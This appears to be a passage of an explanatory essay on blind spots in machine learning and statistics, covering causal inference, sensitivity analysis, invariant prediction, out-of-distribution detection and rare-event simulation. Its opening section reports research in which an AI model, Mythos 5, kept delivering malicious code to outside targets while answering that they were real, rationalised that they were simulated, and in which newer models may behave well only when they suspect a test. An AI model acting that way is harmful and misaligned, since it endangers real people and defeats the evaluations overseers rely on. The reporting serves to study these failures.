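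Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it should barely change the estimated probability that the maintainer was real. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid reason, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mistakes caused only by a lack of information would probably have favoured each conclusion some of the time. A model that had met mostly simulated exercises might reasonably lean towards thinking the maintainer was simulated, but that would not explain why it kept attacking after answering that the target was real.

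Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked even though they answered that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models, all made by Anthropic.

The replay is imperfect evidence because it was itself a simulation, and a model that detected this could have discounted the added statements. A model's answer to a separate question may also not match any judgment it made during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised simulations too often, and they consider their main findings about Mythos 5 sound. Unambiguous evidence did stop Mythos 5 in Anthropic's experiment, which suggests that information still matters to some extent. Together the experiments make it unlikely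 that developers could have prevented the attacks just by telling the model that its targets were real.

### Tests that models recognise

A model that recognizes a test can also look safer than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, two newer Anthropic models, did so in at most 1 percent, and Opus 5.5 never did.

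The newer Anthropic models may be better behaved, but they also mentioned far more often in their reasoning that the exercise might be a test of their conduct. If they behave well only when they suspect a test, their low rates of misconduct will not carry over to ordinary use. Excluding runs that mention a test would not solve the problem, because models do not always write down what they can recognise. Mythos 5 mentioned a test in 2 percent of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its answers mentioned a test of its conduct.

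More scores from such exercises cannot show how a model behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test. Researchers could learn more by making the exercises harder to tell from real work, but the incidents show that giving models access to real systems to do this is dangerous.

### The assumptions of reinforcement learning

Anthropic's tests lacked a situation that nobody had thought to include. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that the mathematics of machine learning encourages such gaps. They focus on reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Their title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. A gambler playing roulette faces risk. The invention of the wheel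 was uncertain in Knight's sense, because nobody could have given it a probability beforehand without already having the idea.

The standard theory describes the world as a Markov decision process, a fixed set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them and fixed rewards. The agent tries to maximise its expected return

$$G=R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2R_3+\dots$$

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.99, a loss 1,000 steps ahead counts for about 0.004 percent of the same loss now, so the agent has almost no incentive to avoid a distant disaster. The theory usually also assumes that the agent will work in the environment it trained in, and that training consists of separate episodes that do not affect each other. A robot trained this way may strain its motors to finish each task slightly faster, because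 the wear never carries over into the next episode.

Researchers have relaxed these assumptions in many ways. Some train agents to withstand disturbances, and others train them on a range of tasks so that they adapt quickly to a new one. But Lehman and colleagues point out that someone still has to specify the disturbances or the range of tasks, so the mathematics still doesn't cover situations nobody foresaw. The theorem that robust agents must have learned a causal model is similarly limited, because it applies to agents that do well across a specified set of interventions.

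Lehman and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that learns to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap, then finds an unknown species whose measurements resemble those of edible ones. A network that generalises smoothly from its training data will classify the mushroom as edible, whereas a sensible forager would leave it alone because it is unfamiliar. A system that detects the novelty must still choose a response, and the right one depends on the situation; for example, leaving a strange mushroom alone is safe, but a robotaxi that stops at a dark traffic light can block an ambulance.

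The main reply is that these assumptions limit what the theory can guarantee, and a trained network may do much better. When a language model is trained on a large part of what people have written, its data includes text about poisonous mushrooms, invasive species and power cuts. The model can also reason about a new case when it arises, look up information or ask for help. Many new situations combine familiar parts, much as Dubai's record rainfall resembled storms elsewhere in GraphCast's training data. Lehman and colleagues accept that larger models and more data have been extremely powerful and that the failures of current models are "a moving target", but they doubt that scale alone will be enough.

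The Mythos 5 incidents support parts of both positions. Fresh copies of the model showed that broad training had given it the knowledge to recognise a real system. It also had hours to reason, but much of its reasoning served to justify continuing. Reasoning at run time can help with a new situation only if the agent acts on sound conclusions, and training that rewards finishing the task may make that less likely. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this effect but call their evidence indirect.

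Lehman and colleagues look to biological evolution for an alternative, since it produces many ways of living at once and changing conditions eliminate those that fail. They cite zebra mussels, which reached North America's Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly through waters unlike those they had evolved in. The example is open to selection bias, because people notice species that thrive in a new place and rarely hear of those that die there. Trilobites lasted more than 200 million years and still became extinct. Evolution preserves life as a whole by letting individual species fail. A city could hardly accept such failures from its taxis, but a developer could let many varied agents fail in simulation.

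Later papers differ on how much of the mathematics needs to change. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) supports the position of Lehman and colleagues and proposes combining ordinary optimisation with an open-ended search for new solutions and goals. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) instead extends the Markov decision process so that the agent's awareness of possible states can grow. It proves that an agent can learn in this setting about as efficiently as existing methods do without unexpected states. Like the rules for adding a new hypothesis to a Bayesian's list, this helps only after the surprise has happened, so it would not save an agent that discovers a poisonous species by eating it.

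## Methods for finding and limiting blind spots

Some methods can reveal a missing cause or condition before it does harm. They all need something beyond the ordinary record, such as an experiment, data from several places, a law of physics or a guess about what might be missing. Other measures limit the harm from gaps that nobody has found.

### Randomised experiments

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets a treatment. The researchers need people they may assign at random, and they obtain an estimate of the treatment's average effect on those people. This deals with hidden common causes, because a lottery makes every hidden cause u about equally common among treated and untreated people, whether or not anyone has thought of it. P(u | x) then equals P(u), and the observed outcomes show the effect of the intervention:

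$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_u P(y\mid x,u)\,P(u)=P(y\mid do(x))$$

A small experiment would show whether model A or model B is right, which even a million of the school's ordinary tutoring records could not do. Suppose the school chooses 50 of 100 pupils by lot and tutors only those 50. If tutoring works as in model A, about 40 of the tutored pupils and 10 of the others will pass. If family encouragement explains everything, as in model B, about 25 will pass in each group.

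Experiments have overturned findings from ordinary records. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes a 1987 study of pregnant women. Those who took 150 to 300 mg of caffeine a day were 2.3 times as likely as those who took none to have a baby with a low birth weight, even after the researchers allowed for smoking and alcohol. In a later trial, women who drank at least three cups of coffee a day were randomly assigned to switch to decaffeinated coffee or carry on as before. The switch had no effect on birth weight.

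The result applies to the population and conditions of the experiment, because P(u) in the formula is the mix of hidden causes among the people who took part. Suppose tutoring raises the pass rate by 30 points for pupils with a quiet place to study and does nothing for the rest. A trial at a school where 80 percent of pupils have such a place will measure an effect of 24 points, but the effect will be only 6 points at a school where 20 percent do. Scale can matter too, since one excellent tutor may be enough for 50 pupils but not for the whole school. Many experiments would also be too slow, too expensive or unethical to run. For example, it would be unethical to assign people at random to smoke.

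### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Without an experiment, researchers can still use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a hidden cause would need to be to explain an association away. In the classic example, studies had found by the late 1950s that smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to die of lung cancer. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and the disease. In response, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated in 1959 how strong such a hidden cause would need to be to account for the association.

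Suppose smoking is harmless, and a hidden factor multiplies the risk of lung cancer by g. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have the factor, the ratio of the two groups' risks is

$$RR=\frac{1+(g-1)\,p_1}{1+(g-1)\,p_0}<\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

However large g is, the ratio stays below p₁/p₀, so the factor would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. For example, if 90 percent of smokers and 10 percent of non-smokers had a factor that multiplied the risk by 100, smokers would have only 8.3 times the risk. Zwahlen (2009) notes in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* that the observed ratio for heavy smokers was about 60. *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) quotes the conclusion of Cornfield and colleagues that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

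Fisher was partly right. Geneticists have since found variants that influence both smoking and lung cancer. But according to Zhang and Small, two copies of such a variant multiply the odds of lung cancer by only about 1.7 among people who smoke the same amount, which is far too little to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer.

The 1959 paper also tested a rival explanation by looking at change over time. Joseph Berkson had argued that the studies might have enrolled smokers and non-smokers who differed in health from the start. According to Zwahlen, the paper's reply was that such a difference should fade as a study goes on, whereas the association between smoking and lung cancer grew stronger.

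VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, condensed this kind of reasoning into a number called the E-value. Let a be the factor by which a hidden cause raises the risk of the outcome, and let b be how many times more common it is among people with the exposure than among people without it. Such a cause can inflate the risk ratio by a factor of at most ab/(a + b − 1). If a and b are equal and the hidden cause accounts for the whole risk ratio RR, both must be at least

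$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

In one study, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk, which gives an E-value of about 7.3. The researchers had no data on whether the mothers smoked. If smoking quadrupled a baby's risk and was twice as common among mothers who did not breastfeed, it could account for a factor of at most 1.6, leaving a risk ratio of about 2.4.

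Anyone can calculate an E-value from a published risk ratio, but it is easy to misread. A hidden cause can explain an association even if one of its links, to the treatment or to the outcome, is weaker than the E-value, provided the other is strong enough. The school's records give a risk ratio of 4 for passing the exam, so the E-value is about 7.5. In model B, encouragement only quadruples a pupil's chance of passing, yet it explains the whole association because every tutored pupil has it and no other pupil does.

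The number also means little without knowing which causes a study has already allowed for. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who did not. The first group lived about 210 days on average and the second about 50. Zhang and Small calculate that hidden differences would have had to add about 100 days to remove the evidence of a benefit. A difference that large was possible because the study had not allowed for how advanced the cancers were, and there was evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminally ill much earlier. Randomised trials later found no benefit.

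VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, warn that several hidden causes can together explain away a result even when its E-value is large. In a survey they discuss, only 34 of 87 articles that reported E-values named a specific variable that might be missing. Which missing variables matter can also change over time. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) gives the example of smoking, whose links with income and class have shifted.

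In practice, analysts need to know how likely a hidden cause is to exceed the threshold given by an E-value. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) calculates that probability, but the analyst must first supply a prior probability for each strength of hidden cause. Almost any reasonable prior leads to the same conclusion for smoking, but the conclusion may depend on the prior when the risk ratio is 1.3.

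### Relations that stay the same everywhere

Data from several hospitals or decades can contain information that one large pooled table lacks. Researchers call each source an environment. If a feature predicts the outcome in the same way in every environment, the link is more likely to reflect a causal mechanism than a local coincidence.

Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction in 2016. The method uses labelled data from several environments to list features that cause the outcome. For every subset of the features, it tests whether the outcome depends on that subset in the same way in every environment. It lists only the features that appear in every subset that passed. If its assumptions hold and the tests have a 5 percent error rate, the list has at least a 95 percent chance of containing no false causes. However, the list is often empty,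 and 20 features require about a million tests.

The method assumes that no hidden cause influences both the features and the outcome, though its users often worry that one does. If there is such a cause, the method can discard true causes or accept false ones, as García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025) point out in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*.

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues extended the idea in 2019 to images and other data that do not come as a list of meaningful variables. In their method, invariant risk minimisation, a network φ converts each input into features, and a final step w converts the features into a prediction. If Rₑ(w, φ) is the average error in environment e, and v stands for any other final step, training seeks

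$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w,\phi)\quad\text{where}\quad R_e(w,\phi)\le R_e(v,\phi)\ \text{for all } e \text{ and } v$$

The condition requires the same final step to be the best one in every environment. Suppose ink around a mole predicts cancer strongly at one clinic and weakly at another. The best weight for ink then differs between the clinics, so a model that uses ink cannot satisfy the condition. A model that uses the mole's shape instead can satisfy it if shape is equally informative at both clinics.

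In Arjovsky and colleagues' main experiment, a network sorted handwritten digits into low and high. Colour matched the label 90 percent of the time in one training environment and 80 percent in the other, but only 10 percent in the test. The researchers had deliberately mislabelled some images, so shape could predict the label at most 75 percent of the time. A network trained the ordinary way relied on colour and scored 17 percent on the test, while one trained with invariant risk minimisation scored 67 percent.

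*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) states that invariant risk minimization recovers the causal features if the environments are diverse enough. That condition is demanding. In the linear model analysed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021), the method needs more training environments than there are unstable features. With five hospitals and ten unstable features, a model can combine the unstable features so that their changes cancel out across those five hospitals. It then satisfies the method's invariance condition and has a lower training error than the model the developers want, but fails at a sixth hospital.

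The result for nonlinear models is worse. A network can behave like the desired model on nearly all inputs that resemble the training data and like an ordinarily trained model on all others. Such a network nearly meets the condition but is no more robust than the ordinary model where robustness matters. The training data cannot reveal this problem, for the same reason that held-out tests cannot distinguish two models that differ only outside the record.

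### Do causal features transfer better?

Restricting a model to causal features may not improve its predictions, even when those features are correctly identified. Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested this in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024), using 16 prediction tasks on subjects such as health, employment and education. For each task, they chose the features that plausibly cause the outcome, trained models in some domains, and tested them in others. Models that used all the features were more accurate in every task, both in familiar domains and in new ones. Using only causal features also did not reduce the accuracy that models lost when they moved to a new domain.

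One reply is that such tests rarely include the changes that make causal features valuable. Salaudeen and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that a fair test of reliance on unstable features must include shifts that make those features misleading. In most popular benchmarks, models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data, which suggests that the benchmarks lack such shifts. This explains why using every feature wins on those benchmarks, but it does not show that misleading shifts are common in practice.

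Fokoué's theorem favours causal features, but only for the worst environment that could occur. Suppose a model with all features is right 85 percent of the time at nine hospitals and 40 percent at a tenth, while a model with only causal features is right 75 percent of the time at all ten. The first model is more accurate on average, at 80.5 percent, but does much worse at the tenth hospital. Nastl and Hardt's results are good evidence that using all the features is the better default for prediction across places like those they studied. Someone who fears a hospital like the tenth has a reason to give up some average accuracy, but needs evidence about that hospital from outside the benchmark.

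García Meixide and Ríos Insua try to use the hidden cause's effect on predictions instead of removing it. In a simple version of their model, suppose each weekly hour of tutoring adds two points to a pupil's score, and keen pupils, who would improve anyway, attend more. At a school where pupils attend two hours on average, the fitted line for the improvement is

$$3x-2=2x+(x-2)$$

The second term is the extra improvement of pupils who attend more than their schoolmates. At another school, where average attendance is five hours with the same spread, the forecast becomes 2x + (x − 5). A pupil who attends five hours is unusually keen at the first school but typical at the second, so the predicted improvement falls from 13 points to 10. The analyst needs attendance figures from the second school but no exam results. The method assumes that the relationship is linear and that hidden causes have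 an average effect of zero at each school. If pupils at the second school are keener overall, the forecast will be too low, and the analyst will not be able to tell why from attendance figures alone.

### Telling a hidden cause from selection

At a single hospital, a hidden common cause and a selective admission policy can produce the same correlations. Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026), in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, show how to tell the two apart using data from many environments. Their program, STRUBI, takes those data and a causal graph of the recorded variables. It returns groups of variables, each labelled as unbiased, affected by a hidden common cause, or affected by selection.

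Suppose age, smoking and salt in the local diet all influence blood pressure and kidney function, but nobody records salt. If two hospitals serve areas with different diets, blood pressure and kidney function will depend on age and smoking differently at each hospital, but the patients' ages and smoking habits need not differ. If the diets are the same but one hospital admits only patients with worse blood pressure and kidney results, its patients will tend to be older and smoke more, so all four recorded variables will differ between the hospitals.

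The program first finds variables whose mechanisms shift between the same environments. It then divides the size of this group by the size of the set containing the group and all its recorded causes, direct and indirect. The salt example gives 2/4, or 0.5, and the admission example gives 4/4, or 1. STRUBI reports selection if the result is at least 0.6 and a hidden common cause otherwise. This cutoff can give the wrong result in small graphs. If age were the only recorded cause, the salt example would give 2/3, and the program would wrongly report selection.

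The researchers tested STRUBI on measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in human immune cells. When they deleted a protein called PKC from the data, STRUBI correctly reported a hidden common cause and found three of the four variables that PKC directly influences. When they kept only the cells with high PKC and then deleted PKC from the data, STRUBI correctly reported selection. It found six of PKC's eight causes but also named some variables that are not causes of PKC in the standard graph.

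This is progress on the question left open by the two hospitals' asthma records, but it requires data from many hospitals. It also assumes that mechanisms change rarely and independently of each other. A national reform that changed admissions and treatment at once would violate that assumption, and the program could misclassify the reform as a single hidden variable.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

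Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that fall in a range or combination of values missing from the training data. A detector learns from the training inputs and gives each new input a score for how unusual it is. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm. For the driver who had never driven below 5 °C, a thermometer and a rule that triggers a warning below that temperature would be enough.

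Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when they are images. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained networks on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The networks assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the training photographs. False alarms can also far outnumber real ones when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it will produce about 100 false alarms for every real one.

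No improvement to the detector helps when a hidden cause changes and the inputs stay the same. If d(x) is the probability of an alarm for input x, the overall alarm rate is

$$\sum_x d(x)\,P(x)$$

The outcome y does not appear in this formula. If P(y | x) changes and P(x) does not, the detector raises as many alarms as before. Similarly, a loaf of rye bread that contains ergot but looks like every other loaf will pass any test of appearance. To detect such a change, someone has to measure the hidden cause or wait for the outcomes.

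Even when the inputs do change, detection has limits. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that a detector trained only on familiar cases cannot approach the best possible one in several general settings, including some where familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap. Suppose a clinic's usual patients are aged 20 to 60, and patients with a new disease are aged 50 to 90. Whether a detector should flag a 55-year-old depends on how common the new disease is, which the old records don't show. Fang and colleagues also found narrower conditions under which learning is possible, so the result does not rule out useful detectors for particular tasks.

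A correct alarm does not necessarily identify the cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a music streaming service with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, or because a database fault replaces some figures with zeros. The researchers simulated both changes and used two methods to estimate the model's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, without waiting to see who left.

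| What changed | Error of a method that assumes listeners changed | Error of a method that assumes the recording changed |
|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault replaced figures with zeros | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was true. An engineer who gets an alarm therefore has to inspect the database before choosing how to respond.

### Supplying the missing regime

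When people know which conditions are missing from the record, they can sometimes use physical laws to produce data for them. NeuralGCM, a weather model, combines the usual equations for the motion of the atmosphere, which also hold in unrecorded weather, with learned corrections for processes it cannot represent with those equations. However, the corrections are learned from past weather, and equations cannot supply a mechanism they leave out. Newton's law of gravity, for example, could not fully account for Mercury's orbit.

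A physics-based model can also generate rare events, but waiting for them takes too long. To study a heatwave that comes once in 10,000 years, researchers would need to simulate at least 100,000 years. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, shorten the wait by steering the simulations:

1. Start 400 runs of a physics-based climate model.
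2. At regular intervals, use a fast AI model to forecast which runs are heading for a heatwave.
3. Copy the promising runs, with small differences, and stop some of the others.
4. Give each run a weight that corrects for the copying. If one run becomes four, each copy counts for a quarter.
5. Add up the weights of the runs that end in a heatwave to estimate its probability.

The researchers checked the results against 50,000 ordinary runs. Their method gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary runs were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. For the rarest events, it could reduce the computing needed by a factor of about 100. The AI model on its own gave wrong frequencies even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade, but it could rank the runs well enough to steer them while the physics-based model produced the weather. The resulting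 probabilities apply to the climate model, and the researchers did not test how closely that model's extremes match real ones.

A more direct approach is to search for one particular disaster. In 2012, Hurricane Sandy turned sharply west and struck the US East Coast, a path unique in the record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) looked for small changes to the weather that would have sent other hurricanes the same way. They used NeuralGCM to calculate how each change in the starting conditions would affect the pressure near Sandy's landfall two to four days later, then adjusted them step by step, penalizing large changes.

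Hurricane Fiona went north to Canada in 2022. When researchers altered its starting conditions in a simulation, it turned west and reached a pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Hurricane Sandy. They got similar results for four other hurricanes. They also made 1,000 random changes of similar size to Fiona's starting conditions, and none of those runs came close to the disaster they had found. A planner who relied on random variations would probably have missed it. But the search does not show how likely such a storm is, and the model's grid was too coarse to represent a hurricane's core.

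StormGen, the rainstorm generator described in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, learns from past storms instead of using equations. In a test, it generated 32 storms for each of 96 withheld storm windows. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4 percent of the generated storms came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and peak rainfall. This share did not fall systematically as the storms became more severe.

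That result is encouraging for a model trained on a few hundred storms, even though its developers had set it to produce extreme ones. However, the model tends to make storms too long and too wet. Given one hour of Hurricane Harvey's rain, its median forecast for two watersheds near Houston was 268 mm over the next day, compared with a reference figure of 168 mm. The developers therefore recommend using the generated storms to test flood defences, but not to estimate how often floods will occur without further calibration.

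All these methods require someone to name the condition first. Hakim and Agrawal looked for a storm like Sandy because Sandy had happened. Before December 2025, Waymo could simulate a citywide power cut only if someone thought of it.

### Protection without a diagnosis

Abstention means that a system declines to answer and passes the case to a person. If a wrong answer carries a loss of L and abstaining a loss of c, the system should abstain whenever its chance of error is above c/L. For a mushroom that might be deadly, L is so large that the system should abstain on even a tiny doubt. But the rule needs an accurate estimate of the chance of error, which usually comes from the same record as the prediction. The pneumonia models gave patients with asthma a low risk, so a rule based on that risk would have sent those patients home. Abstentions can also arrive all at once, as Waymo's requests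 for confirmation did, so the people who handle them need spare capacity.

A fallback system takes over when the main one fails or seems unreliable. For example, a weather service can keep running a physics-based forecast alongside an AI model. If each system fails on 1 percent of occasions and the failures are independent, both fail together on one occasion in 10,000. If a common cause makes them fail together every time, the fallback adds nothing. A useful fallback should therefore depend on different data and mechanisms, which makes it expensive. Staff must also keep practising with it, or it may fail when they need it.

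Developers can limit early harm by releasing a system to a few users first. If a hospital tried the pneumonia model on 20 patients with asthma and followed them at home, several deaths would reveal the error, but the hospital could stop before the policy reached thousands. Staged release works less well when outcomes take months to appear, as with loan defaults. A small release can also miss problems that appear only at scale. Fifty robotaxis might send too few requests during a power cut to overload the staff, and a month without a power cut would not show how they handle one. Staged release also delays any benefits for everyone outside the first group.

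Limiting exposure limits the damage, whatever the cause. A bank can cap its lending in any one region, and a developer can run an AI agent without internet access or with a small budget. These limits also prevent some profit or useful work. They can fail too, as in Anthropic's security exercises, when a configuration mistake left the internet connection open.

Deciding how much protection to buy still requires a judgment about probability. Suppose the lender with 100 loans can pay $5,000 a year for insurance that would cover $500,000 of losses in a bad year. On average, the insurance pays for itself if bad years come more often than once a century. Thirty years without a bad year are consistent with any rate up to about one year in ten, so the lender can't tell from the record whether the price is fair. If one bad year would bankrupt the lender, it has good reason to buy the insurance anyway,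 provided the insurer can survive the same year.
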